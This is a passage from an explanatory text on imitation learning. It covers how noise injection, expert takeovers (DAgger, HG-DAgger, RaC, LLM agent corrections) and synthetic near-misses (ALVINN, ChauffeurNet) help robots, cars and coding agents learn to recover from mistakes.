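DART still alternates between recording and training. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary in theory, and that one round of recording with simple noise is enough. The engineer chooses a noise level σ and a fraction of the runs to leave without noise. In the other runs, a program adds σz to each of the expert's actions, where z is a random vector of length at most 1, but records the original action. The learner then trains on all the runs together by ordinary behaviour cloning, and nobody needs to run it until training is finished.

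If half the runs are clean, their main theorem on noise injection gives the bound

J_run ≤ C · T · J_demo / σ².

J_demo is the learner's expected squared error in choosing actions on the demonstrations, summed over the T steps. J_run is the expected squared distance between the learner's own rollout and the expert's from the same starting point, also summed over the steps. It counts both states and actions, and each step contributes at most 1. C depends on the system but not on T or σ.

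With disturbances, the factor between the two errors grows only in proportion to T, whereas on undisturbed data it can grow exponentially. The σ² appears because a wider disturbance allows a more precise estimate of the expert's response, as with k in the one-dimensional example. Doubling σ divides the factor by four, but the more varied data may be harder for the learner to fit.

Previous analyses had an extra term that grew with the noise, which made tiny disturbances look best. Zhang and colleagues remove this term by mixing in clean runs. Most real systems are not linear, so disturbed runs drift away from the path that the expert would follow undisturbed, and a learner trained only on them may be more accurate near that path than on it. To show that clean runs matter, they construct two experts that a single clean run would tell apart. When there are many controls, a moderate number of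 disturbed runs will almost certainly fail to distinguish them. Any learner with only disturbed runs then has an error of at least about c²σ⁴ on one of the two, where c measures how sharply the expert's response can bend. Roughly, two responses that agree at a distance σ from the path can still differ by cσ² on the path, and the error is the square of that difference.

The theorem does not require repeated interaction because the disturbances already lead to the states that matter. A learner's mistakes affect the world only through its controls, and the disturbances act through the same controls. A steering error can push a car sideways or turn it, but it can't lift the car off the road, so the learner needs no examples of a car in the air. The system magnifies disturbances most where it magnifies small errors most, so noise of equal strength in every direction produces the widest range of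 examples where recovery is most urgent.

This reasoning only covers a learner that already stays close to the expert. It also assumes that the expert is stable, meaning that after a disturbance it returns exponentially fast to the path it would otherwise have taken. The system and both policies must be smooth, without jumps or sharp corners, because the proof treats everything near the path as almost linear. Their smoothness also limits how large σ can be. The expert's action must depend only on the current state, which the learner must be able to observe.

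Real tasks often break these assumptions. For example, the force on a gripper changes abruptly when it touches a cup. Small disturbances to the driver's steering would also probably not have corrected ALVINN's reliance on the ditch. Zhang and colleagues expect their results to extend to piecewise smooth systems, and they leave open how much repeated interaction adds in practice. Their theorem shows that a good bound is possible without running the learner during data collection, but it does not rule out benefits from observing the learner's failures.

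In one set of simulations, one round of noise injection performed about as well as DAgger and DART on Half-Cheetah and was more reliable than either on Humanoid. DAgger could suffer from the learner's poor rollouts, and DART could concentrate its noise in too few directions. Larger disturbances gave better results up to a point. At σ = 1, the noise changed each control on Half-Cheetah by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. A learner that copied the expert's commands improved with this much noise, while one that copied the disturbed actions failed badly. The share of clean runs made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

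### People and delicate work

The experts in those simulations were neural networks, which respond within one time step. A person may need a fifth of a second to notice a deviation, so if the computer records ten steps a second, the first two labels after a disturbance are based on where the robot was before it. In the one-dimensional example, an expert with a delay of one step would still command 0 at x = 0.1, and the learner would copy this failure to correct the deviation. Holding each disturbance for longer would give the person time to react, but the person would then start to push against the disturbance. The learner would copy that too, and would push even when there was no disturbance.

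Steering a machine that keeps going slightly wrong is also tiring. Laskey and colleagues point out that their proof assumes the disturbances don't affect the demonstrator, which may not be true of people. Because α is a guess, someone may have to repeat the recording at several noise levels to find a good one.

Delicate tasks tolerate less noise. An unexpected movement of 5 mm is harmless while a robot arm crosses open space, but it can ruin the insertion of a tightly fitting peg. Zhang and colleagues accept that equal noise in every direction may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. One remedy is to vary the noise over the task, as Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* with a simulated robot arm that inserts a table leg and screws it in. Their strongest noise had a standard deviation of 5 mm, compared with commanded movements of 25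 mm.

The demonstrator was a program with some human habits. It paused for a hidden number of steps, repeated its alignment movements and followed a plan fixed at the start, so its actions depended on history as well as on the current state. Zhang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover an expert like that. Moderate noise raised the success rate both when the policy observed the scene before every action and when it carried out eight or more planned actions between observations, but poorly chosen noise levels made the policy worse. Zeng and colleagues tried leaving between 60% and 90% of the runs clean, and the lower end of that range was too low. Zhang and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, uses an even split of clean and noisy runs.

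Some of the difficulty came from the expert program's memory of which stage it had reached. A disturbance could push the robot back into an earlier stage just after the program had moved on to the next, so that two nearly identical scenes had different labels. Zeng and colleagues also had to restrict the learner to a single moment's observation, without velocity, because the recorded motion now reflected the disturbances as well as the expert's commands, and the learner could have confused the two.

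Disturbances can also mislead policies that plan several actions at once, as many current robot policies do, because a sequence of labels can be wrong as a plan even when each label is correct for the state in which the expert gave it. Suppose that in the one-dimensional example the robot is at x = 0.1 and the next disturbance is −0.05. The expert commands −0.07, the robot lands exactly on the path, and the expert then commands 0, so the recorded sequence is −0.07, 0. Without the disturbance, the same first action would have taken the robot to 0.05, where the right second action is −0.035.

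Zeng and colleagues were mainly studying how long a robot should act before looking again, and they don't regard this as a clean test. It is still a reason not to take the noise settings from a theorem about an idealised expert. When the demonstrator behaves more like a person, the noise level and the share of clean runs seem to need tuning for each task.

### Adding the disturbances afterwards

The demonstrator can avoid the disturbances if a program adds them to the recording later. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) does this with recordings of an expert's takeovers. A program picks positions near the recorded path, as if a disturbance had moved the robot there, and computes a smooth movement that rejoins the path a few steps further on. The learner trains on these movements together with the original recordings. These movements are easy to compute because the actions are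 target positions for the robot's joints, but working out how to recover a dropped object would be much harder.

Like DART, the method fits the noise to the learner's errors. The shape of the noise comes from comparing the learner's predictions with the expert's recorded actions. Its size is harder to measure, because a learner may pass an obstacle on the opposite side from the expert and end up far from the recorded path without making a mistake.

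Wang and Kantor deal with this by blending the expert's actions with the learner's. Their learner is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random numbers and gradually removing the noise. If a program adds a little noise to the expert's action and the policy removes it, the result stays close to the expert's action. With more noise, the result moves towards what the policy would have done alone. The program runs these blends in simulation at 13 settings and measures how far from the expert's path the robot settles. It then extrapolates to estimate this distance, w, for a policy without any guidance. The formula α = Tw² then replaces the guess in DART.

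The main test used a simulated three-link arm that had to reach targets among obstacles, with a planning program as the expert. Behaviour cloning on 500 demonstrations succeeded 68.0% of the time. The table shows the success rates after further rounds of takeovers. The unit of noise is a joint's typical movement in one step.

| Noise added to the takeover recordings | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
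|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 85.1% | 89.1% |
| 4 | 82.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| 8 | 83.9% | 85.1% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 83.2% | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| Fitted to the learner | 82.0% | 86.5% | 89.3% |

The best fixed noise level fell as the learner improved, from between 8 and 16 after the first round to between 2 and 4 after the fourth. This is good evidence for the idea behind DART, since a better learner makes smaller errors and needs practice with smaller deviations. By the fifth round, a level of 16 was worse than adding no noise at all. The fitted noise beat takeovers without noise by an average of 2.8 percentage points. But a fixed level of 4 did just as well, so the main benefit of fitting the noise is that nobody has to try several levels.

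The second test was a realistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever in a cramped space. After one round, fitted noise gave a success rate of 68.8%, against 57.4% for takeovers alone. After two rounds, the lead shrank to 63.4% against 58.1%. The size of this gain is very uncertain, given three repetitions and standard errors of about four to six points. The program also changed the recorded joint positions without redrawing the camera images, so the learner's two inputs no longer quite matched.

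### Disturbing what the expert perceives

Independent disturbances tend to cancel out, so they rarely get a good demonstrator into serious trouble. When a robot misjudges the position of a cube, it reaches steadily for the wrong place, closes its gripper on nothing and has to begin the grasp again. Small disturbances to the controls seldom cause this kind of mistake.

Minelli, Turrisi and colleagues (2025), in *CroSTAta*, produced such mistakes by disturbing a simulated expert's perception instead of its controls. The expert was a neural network that had learned its tasks by trial and error and normally received the objects' exact positions. A program gave it false positions for several steps in a row, which made it miss a grasp or bump into something. The expert recovered once the program restored the true positions.

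With this method, the expert's own commands are wrong during the disturbance. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the expert perceives x as 0.1 higher than it is. The expert then settles at x = −0.14, where it commands 0.028, just enough to stay there, instead of the correct 0.098. Minelli and colleagues therefore masked the disturbed steps but kept them as context.

They recorded 1,000 episodes for each of four tasks. In preliminary tests, several network designs did better when trained on these recordings than on successful runs alone. The main experiment compared designs that were all trained on the recovery data, so it adds little evidence about the value of the recoveries. Inserting a peg into the side of a box remained difficult, with the best design succeeding 18.3% of the time and a standard one 7.7%.

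In another task, a humanoid robot had to move a box. The expert coped so well with the false positions that it made few real corrections, and all the designs performed about equally well. The disturbance has to be strong enough to cause a mistake that the expert needs to correct. Finding that strength is easier in simulation, where all these experiments took place, because a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

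## Taking over when the learner goes wrong

People can also let the learner act, wait for it to make a mistake and then show it how to recover. Every near-miss in the data is then the learner's own, which avoids the risk that invented failures may not resemble real ones. But the learner has to act before it is competent, and somebody has to be ready to help.

### Labelling the learner's rollouts

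The classic version is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced alongside their theory of compounding error. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. That policy then runs, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined set, and runs that policy in the next round. Santana describes the expert as continually deciding whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have been.

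The first few policies may make mistakes that later ones never will, and labelling those mistakes is partly wasted effort. DAgger therefore has an optional mixing parameter, βᵢ, which lets the expert share control in round i:

πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ.

Here π* is the expert, π̂ᵢ is the current learner and πᵢ is the mixture of the two that acts. At each step, the expert's action takes effect with probability βᵢ and the learner's with probability 1 − βᵢ, but the label is always the expert's action. Usually β₁ is 1, so the first round is an ordinary demonstration. If βᵢ is 0.5ⁱ⁻¹, the expert controls about half of the steps in the second round and a quarter in the third. In the simplest version, β drops to 0 after the first round. The theory only requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero.

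Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In the first, a person taught a simple linear policy to steer a kart around a track floating in space. Each lap provided about 1,000 labelled situations. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training, and never fell off after fifteen.

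The second game was *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a policy that copied it had no example of what to do when it was right up against one, and often got stuck. DAgger policies got stuck too, but then received labels for those positions and learned to get free. Halving β every round gave an average distance of 3,030 per stage, against 2,980 when β dropped straight to 0. Ross and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this small difference arose because an occasional action from the expert freed Mario, so the early rounds contained fewer near-identical examples of him stuck in one place.

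DAgger also makes the linear bound, uTε, usable, because it trains the learner on the states the learner itself reaches, which are the states ε refers to. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have, and it requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT. The kart needed far fewer rounds than there were steps in a lap, so the requirement seems higher than necessary, at least for easy tasks.

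### Why people need working controls

A planning program can label a situation without controlling the car, but a person finds this much harder. Suppose a car is drifting left and the right response is to turn the wheel five degrees to the right. With β = 0, the learner is steering, so the driver turns a disconnected wheel by five degrees and sees the car drift further. The driver naturally turns it to ten degrees, then twenty, so the labels record a reaction to the unresponsive wheel instead of the correct steering angle.

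Sharing control doesn't fully solve this. If β is 0.5, the car obeys the driver at about half the steps, chosen at random. If the driver adapts by turning the wheel twice as far, the labels will be twice as large as they should be for a learner that will later have full control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) compares the effect to a lag in the controls and notes that pilots tend to overcorrect when they know an automatic system is limiting their authority. Switching between two controllers can even cause instability when each is stable on its own.

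In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over completely, drives back to safety and returns control to the learner. Only the steps where the person is driving go into the training data, so every label comes from someone who is controlling the car.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. They trained a policy to imitate 10,000 of a driver's actions, then refined it over five rounds, adding at most 2,000 more actions in each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose results became erratic in later rounds as β fell and the driver had less control. This pattern fits the explanation about lag, which Kelly and colleagues present only as a hypothesis.

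Kelly and colleagues also tested the method in a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision in about a kilometre of driving. Over a similar distance, the DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. These counts are too small to show which of the two interactive methods is safer, and Kelly and colleagues treat them only as a reason for further testing.

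### Letting the learner ask for help

HG-DAgger requires a person to watch the learner the whole time. If the learner could detect when it was going wrong, it could request help, and one person might supervise several robots.

A common approach is to train several networks on the same task and request help when their outputs disagree by more than a set threshold. A human driver's takeovers can help set this threshold. Kelly and colleagues recorded the disagreement each time the driver took over, and used the average of the most recent quarter of these values as the threshold. In simulation, a car that started where disagreement was above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as one that started below it, and left the road 20 times as often.

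Disagreement between networks is misleading when a task has more than one good solution. If a robot can go around an obstacle on either side, some networks may choose left and others right, even though the situation is familiar to all of them. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) instead uses the training loss of a single diffusion policy. It adds noise to the action the policy has just chosen and checks how well the policy can identify that noise. The policy does this well in situations like those in its training data, whichever side it chose, and poorly elsewhere. The robot asks for help when the loss stays above a high percentile of the training losses for several steps in a row.

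In simulation, Lee and colleagues tested how well each signal predicted failure in policies that succeeded about half the time. They used the F1 score, which is high only if most failures trigger a request and most requests come before failures. Their signal scored 42.7% higher than disagreement between networks. Across all their tasks, policies trained with their signal succeeded 20.6% more often, given the same number of expert interventions.

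A robot's request for help can include its plan. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which an uncertain robot shows the teacher what it intends to do, such as where it will grasp an object. If the plan is right, the teacher approves it and it becomes a demonstration. If the robot has chosen the blue block when someone asked for the red one, the teacher can relabel the plan as a correct way to pick up the blue block. Otherwise the teacher demonstrates the right action. This suits robots that choose among ready-made skills every few seconds, but not vehicles that adjust their steering ten times a second, because a person couldn't approve each adjustment in time.

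The teacher's answers also show how well the robot's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. The user can set a target, such as having requests catch 90% of the robot's mistakes, and a program adjusts the threshold to meet it. The robot also makes some requests at random, presumably because the program would otherwise have little data on mistakes made with low uncertainty. Those mistakes are the main weakness of any system that relies on the learner to ask. ALVINN learned to steer by a ditch, and a network like that might show little uncertainty until the ditch was on the other side.

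### Going back before going on

In HG-DAgger, the person chooses how to get out of trouble. Hu and colleagues found that people who take over from a robot mostly continue the task. In their simulated assembly task, frames of this kind of correction outnumbered frames of recovery by 3 to 1, rising to 10 to 1 in later rounds. Their method, RaC, has two rules that change this.

Under the first rule, every takeover starts with a recovery, in which the operator brings the robot back to a familiar state, and ends with a correction, in which the operator completes the current step. The operator holds a virtual-reality controller and presses a button to take over. A heat map on the camera display shows where the grippers went in the original demonstrations, to help the operator find a familiar state. This rule produced only one to two frames of correction for every frame of recovery.

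The second rule is to end the episode once the step is complete. Hanging a shirt takes five steps: taking the hanger off the rack, passing it to the other gripper, inserting it into each side of the collar, and hanging up the shirt. If a person completes the third step and the robot continues, the fourth begins with the shirt in a position the policy might never leave it in. Stopping also lets the operator spend more time on the early steps that are blocking progress. Data for the later steps can be collected once the policy reaches them on its own. In the simulated task, ending episodes early gave better results for the same amount of data.

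Returning to a starting position can be easier to learn than pushing on because it takes less precision. Suppose an attempt can start with the hanger anywhere within 10 cm of some point, but the hanger must come within 1 cm of the collar's opening to go in. The region the policy must reach to return then has 1,000 times the volume of the region it must reach to finish, so a rough imitation of the operator may be enough. From the starting position, the policy can use what it learned from the original demonstrations, while pushing on from a bad position may require a different skill for each way of going wrong.

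A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let q be the chance that an attempt at a step succeeds, and r the chance that the policy gets back to a good starting position after a failed attempt. If attempts are independent and there is no time limit, the chance P of eventually completing the step satisfies P = q + (1 − q)rP, so

P = q / (1 − (1 − q)r).

With q = 0.8 and no ability to return, P is 0.8, and a task of five such steps succeeds 33% of the time. If the policy can return nine times out of ten (r = 0.9), P rises to 0.976 and the whole task succeeds 88% of the time, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. Without returning, each attempt would have to succeed almost 98% of the time to match that. The advantage disappears when r is close to zero, as it might be after a robot has crushed the takeout box it was packing.

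### Five hours or eighty-nine

After training on five hours of data, the RaC policy hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. Hu and colleagues compare this with ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier project from another laboratory, which had a 75% success rate at shirt hanging after training on more than 5,000 demonstrations. They estimate that those demonstrations lasted about 89 hours in total, assuming one minute each. The estimate leaves out 3,313 demonstrations of a messier version of the task, which the earlier policy also trained on.

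The comparison that suggests this very large saving is uncontrolled, because the two projects used different robots, operators and networks. With 60 trials, the 95% confidence interval for RaC's success rate is about 66% to 87%, so the two policies could be equally good or several points apart in either direction. The five hours may also understate the work, because they exclude rollouts that succeeded without help, which somebody still had to supervise and which were added to the training data.

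The same-laboratory comparison is more reliable because it used the same robot, network and amount of human data. On shirt hanging, RaC needed at most half as much data as ordinary full demonstrations to reach the same performance. It also consistently outperformed the team's own version of HG-DAgger, which beat full demonstrations. Full demonstrations took too many resources to scale up on the other two real tasks, sealing a container and packing a takeout box. Cutting the data by at least half on one task is useful, but that reduction is much smaller than the ratio of 89 hours to five suggests.

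Hu and colleagues also found that policies from later rounds retried more often and succeeded more often. Among successful rollouts, the average number of recoveries rose roughly linearly with the policy's success rate. This is a correlation, and later policies had also trained on more data of every kind, which could have improved their first attempts too. A more direct test would be to interrupt some rollouts whenever the policy starts to back off and measure how far its success rate falls.

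### Corrections on commercial robots

By late 2025, researchers were also using expert takeovers to train large general-purpose robot models. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its training method, Recap, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from experts who take over by remote control. The robot's tasks include folding laundry and making espresso.

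Physical Intelligence, the company behind the model, points out that copying the robot's own attempts would teach it to repeat its mistakes. A second network therefore estimates how well things are likely to turn out from each situation, and a program uses these estimates to mark each action as better or worse than expected. The model receives this mark as an extra input during training, and engineers can set it to "better" when the robot is working. Recap can therefore learn something from the steps that led into trouble, which HG-DAgger and RaC leave out. But because Recap combines corrections with reinforcement learning, its success is weak evidence of what the corrections would achieve alone.

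People still step in when such robots do paid work. Physical Intelligence reports that Weave, a robot company, tested the related model π0.6 on full loads of laundry. Adding Weave's data to the model's pre-training halved the number of human interventions per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. This suggests that a company could collect takeovers for training with little extra effort, by recording the interventions its staff have to make anyway. The comparison doesn't measure the value of training on those takeovers.

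### A stronger model as the rescuer

A language-model agent that repairs software works in turns. In each turn, it writes some reasoning and a command, such as to open a file or run a test, and then receives the result. All of this becomes part of its input for the next turn, so an early wrong guess about where the bug is can influence everything that follows.

The theory suggested that text models need recovery examples less than robots do, but Foster and colleagues' guarantee assumed that the learner can represent its demonstrator, which may not hold when a small model copies a much larger one. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether students' histories drift away from the expert's. They ran student and expert models 50 times each on ten programming tasks, converted each history into a list of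 numbers representing its content, and measured how far apart the two models' histories were. The gap grew sharply between about the 10th and 30th turns and then more slowly, even though the students had trained on the expert's runs.

Lauffer and colleagues' remedy is to let the student start and have the expert take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. The expert receives the history in its usual format, with no hint that another model wrote it. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the expert then found it, wrote a fix, tested it and submitted it. The researchers kept only runs whose fix passed all the tests, and masked the student's turns. They also removed runs in which an agent repeated the same command three times in a row or read files 20 times in a row, because some of these runs had passed the tests.

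The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests to check each fix. A 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% of them at the start. Training on 2,000 complete expert runs raised this to 34.4%, while training on 961 takeovers and 961 complete expert runs raised it to 39.0%. The relative improvement over expert runs alone was 13% for this student and 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student. Adding more complete expert runs brought the larger student to 40.0%.

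Without masking, the larger student also copied its own turns from before the takeover and solved only 31.8% of the problems. Nearly all the benefit disappeared, even though every run had ended in a correct fix. Masking made no difference for the smaller student, which Lauffer and colleagues tested on a related set of problems called SWE-bench Lite. Later takeovers seemed slightly more useful. The larger student solved 31.0% of the problems after training on takeovers in the first few turns and 32.6% after training on those from turn 16 onwards, but the difference is only eight problems and could easily be due to chance.

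Language models also make the original form of DAgger practical again. People struggle to label the right action when their choice will have no effect, but a model writes the same next command from the history whether or not anyone will run it. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, therefore had a teacher model write a command at every turn as the label. The teacher's command ran with probability β, and otherwise the student's ran. They lowered β during training. In a second version, the student acted alone at first and the teacher then finished the task.

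The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher had 30 billion. The table shows how many problems in SWE-bench Verified each student solved after training. In on-policy distillation, the strongest alternative, the student acts alone and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each word the student writes.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
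| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying the teacher's complete runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher share control turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Sharing control turn by turn beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points for the two students. Li and colleagues used 466 of the 500 problems because the other 34 would not run on their system, so these leads amount to about 18 and 17 problems. Either lead could be partly luck, but the last four methods finish in the same order for both students, so luck is less likely to explain the whole pattern. The reinforcement-learning students practised on only 293 problems, so their low scores are not a fair measure of that method.

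Sharing control helped early in training. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B student had solved 20 of 100 test problems, compared with 13 for on-policy distillation. A weak student acting alone often gets stuck and produces little worth labelling, but an occasional command from the teacher keeps the run going, much as the planner's actions freed Mario. Copying complete runs was weaker later in training. As the data grew, a student trained this way moved away from the teacher's word choices again in situations it had reached itself, and its score stopped improving.

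Software also lets a teacher undo a mistake before the learner continues. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the student finish its attempt, and the teacher then replaces only the first wrong step. The student restarts from that point and completes the task itself. A student with 7 billion parameters trained this way averaged 46.1 on eight sets of mathematical and factual questions, compared with 43.0 when it was trained on the same number of tasks by copying complete teacher runs. Adding reinforcement learning that started from just before the student's errors raised the score to 52.3, slightly above the teacher's 51.1.

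But the corrected run omits the wrong step, so the student learns to avoid the mistake without seeing how to recover from it. That may be enough for a mathematics problem. An agent that has already deleted a file or sent a message needs to know what to do next, and to demonstrate this the teacher has to continue from the situation the mistake created, as it does in the methods of Lauffer, Li and their colleagues.

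### The costs of waiting for real mistakes

The most obvious drawback of takeovers is the human attention they require. HG-DAgger and RaC need one person watching each robot, and as the learner improves, that person waits longer for each useful mistake. Having the learner request help reduces the waiting but misses the mistakes it doesn't detect. Noise injection produces recoveries in every demonstration, and Zhang and colleagues' theory suggests that one round can make repeated interaction unnecessary when the system is smooth and the expert is stable. Where those conditions roughly hold, it makes sense to try noise first and keep takeovers for the failures that remain.

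For language models, supervision takes computing time instead. In Lyu and colleagues' method, the teacher used an average of 811 tokens (words or pieces of words) per correction on a mathematics task and 1,260 on a search task, and most tasks needed no more than one correction. Li and colleagues' teacher must write a command at every turn of every run.

Timing is a particular problem for people. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres in the half-second that a driver might need to react, and Kelly and colleagues say that their method is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise danger and respond. Late takeovers can also leave a gap in the data. Suppose a driver always takes over when the car is 0.8 metres off centre. The data will include labels for the car at 0.5 metres pointing towards the centre, as it returns, but none for the car at 0.5 metres pointing away from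 it. The next policy may therefore let the car drift to 0.8 metres before turning back. DAgger's labels cover the whole drift, and a driver could cover more of it by taking over at different distances, including some where the danger is still small.

The method also depends on a teacher who can recover from the learner's mistakes. A person who is excellent at hanging shirts may have had little practice with a hanger caught in a sleeve, and a strong model may not be able to rescue a run that has gone badly wrong. Lauffer and colleagues first used tasks that models were known to be able to solve, and 62.3% of the takeover runs on them succeeded. On a harder set, only 12% did, so most of the teacher's runs there produced nothing to learn from. In software, tests filter out failed rescues, but a bad recovery on a robot can go into the training data unless somebody notices it.

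Lyu and colleagues classed a task as too hard to teach if five corrections weren't enough. After reinforcement learning, their student solved about a quarter of such tasks in a held-out set. So when corrections fail, the task isn't always beyond the learner; the teacher may just have given the wrong kind of help.

Finally, a partly trained learner can do real damage before anyone takes over. A robot arm can bend its gripper or crush what it is holding, and a car can injure someone. By contrast, a kart that falls off its track reappears in the middle, and a coding agent in an isolated copy of a project can't break anything that matters. Kelly and colleagues used a real car with a safety driver in it at all times, but they still simulated the obstacles so that the learner's collisions damaged nothing.

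## Hazards made in software

A hazard that exists only in software can't bend a gripper or injure anyone. A program can create one by editing a photograph, altering a recorded drive or simulating a whole scene. In each case, the program has to supply both what the learner would observe in the bad state and what the learner should do there. An error in either can teach the learner something false.

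### Moving the van in the picture

Pomerleau decided against having a driver swerve and edited ALVINN's camera images instead. *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* explains that because he knew the camera's position and angle, a program could work out which patch of road each pixel showed, provided the ground was flat. The program could then redraw the scene as it would look from somewhere else on the road.

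For every real image, Pomerleau made 14 copies, each randomly shifted sideways by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees. Training took about 50 cycles, each using one real image, so five minutes of careful driving produced roughly 700 views in which the van appeared to be off course.

The driver's steering was right only for the van's real position, so each altered image needed a new label. Pomerleau calculated it with a rule called pure pursuit, which picks a point on the driver's path some distance ahead and steers along a circular arc to reach it. Let l be the look-ahead distance, and let d be how far the van would end up from that point if it drove straight ahead for l. An arc of radius r that starts in the van's current direction has its centre r metres to one side, so Pythagoras's theorem gives r² = l² + (r − d)². Solving for r gives

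r = (l² + d²) / (2d).

Suppose the driver was going straight, the program shifts the view by 1 metre, and the look-ahead is 30 metres. Then r = (900 + 1)/2, or about 450 metres, which is a very gentle curve. Pomerleau considered the rule a fairly good approximation to how people steer. He cites measurements in which people driving at 50 kilometres per hour responded to a 1-metre displacement with arcs of radius 511 to 1,194 metres. The rule gives a radius in that range if the look-ahead is a few metres longer than 30. Errors in direction need much stronger corrections. A rotation of 6 degrees with no shift makes d about 3.1 metres and r about 145 metres.

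The first version of the image editing had a serious flaw. Shifting the view to one side exposes a strip of ground that the camera never saw, and the program has to fill it. It originally copied the nearest visible ground, which smeared the painted line at the edge of the road sideways across the strip. The length of the smear and the correct steering angle both depended on the size of the shift, so the network learned to steer by the smear. It drove badly with real images, which contained no smears.

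Pomerleau filled the strip along lines parallel to the van's direction of travel, because road edges and lane markings usually run that way. He trained one network on each version and tested both on 100 real images. The average steering error fell from 3.5 to 2.2 units, where one unit is the gap between neighbouring directions among the network's 30 steering options. The test had to use real images because a network that steered by smears would have done very well on smeared ones.

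The method also assumes that the ground is flat. A small hill causes little distortion, but a parked car stands well above the road, and a program that treats it as part of the ground will distort it when the viewpoint moves. The edited images therefore work better for empty roads than for busy streets.

### Drawing a collision

In 2018, Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, applied the idea to driving in traffic by editing the car's path instead of a photograph. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a system that received a simplified overhead drawing of the road, with boxes for other vehicles, and predicted where its own car should go next. To move the car in such a drawing, the program only has to draw its box somewhere else.

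The network learned from about 60 days of human driving. To create a near-miss, a program moved the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre along each axis and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. It then fitted a smooth curve from the original start, through the new midpoint, to the original end. The network received the first half of the curve as history and learned to predict the second half, which returned to the driver's path. These altered examples counted for a tenth as much as real ones, so that the network wouldn't learn to drive erratically.

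Some of the new curves ran off the road or through another vehicle. Bansal and colleagues kept them on purpose, and added penalties for such events to the usual imitation loss. The collision penalty is

L = (1/N) Σ B(x, y) · O(x, y),

where the sum runs over the N pixels of the drawing, B is the predicted probability that the car will cover a pixel, and O is 1 if another object is there and 0 otherwise. If the network gives a probability of 0.3 to covering a pixel of a parked van, that pixel adds 0.3 to the sum. A similar penalty applies to pixels off the road.

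The penalties needed artificial collisions because the human drivers had none. Once a network follows the recorded paths closely, its predictions hardly ever overlap with another vehicle, and the penalty falls to almost nothing. But in an artificial collision, the imitation loss rewards the curve that runs into the van while the penalty discourages it. Bansal and colleagues therefore switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, training the network on those with only the penalties and some related terms. This resembles masking, except that it removes good actions from the training target as well as bad ones.

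They compared five versions of the network, using 20 simulated variations of each situation. All five handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane-keeping. When the car started off-centre on the approach to a bend, the version trained only on real paths never recovered. The version that added altered paths recovered in the half of the tests with lower starting speeds. The two versions that used altered paths, penalties and less emphasis on imitation recovered every time.

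Getting past a parked car was harder. The version that switched imitation off for half of the examples collided in 10% of the tests, while the other four collided in about half of them. One of those four had the same penalties and altered paths, but gave imitation half its usual weight throughout. Practice at returning to the lane evidently didn't teach the network to avoid obstacles, and the way the losses were combined made a large difference. Behind a slow car, the best version was twice too aggressive in trying to pass and grazed the left edge of the road.

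With 20 tests per situation, the smaller differences mean little, but a change from no recoveries to 20 is convincing. The Register's *Waymo presents ChauffeurNet, a neural net designed to copy human driving* reported that the network also drove a real minivan on Waymo's private test track, and that the company's own planner was still mostly hand-written rules. Bansal and colleagues accepted that their network was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning. The work's lasting contribution is probably the finding that artificial near-misses work better when the training also penalises what makes them dangerous.

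### A failed grasp that never happened

Unlike an edited path, a full simulator calculates what happens after each action. A simulated robot arm can miss an object, knock it aside and try again, and the program controlling it can read every position exactly. This used to be difficult because someone had to build the scene and write the control program for each new task.

*ARSTAG* (Li, Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses language models for most of that work. The system starts from one photograph of a table and an instruction, such as "pick up a screw". It reconstructs the relevant objects in a simulator and writes a program that performs the task there. The program repeats the task with different layouts, lighting and backgrounds until it has about 1,000 successful demonstrations.

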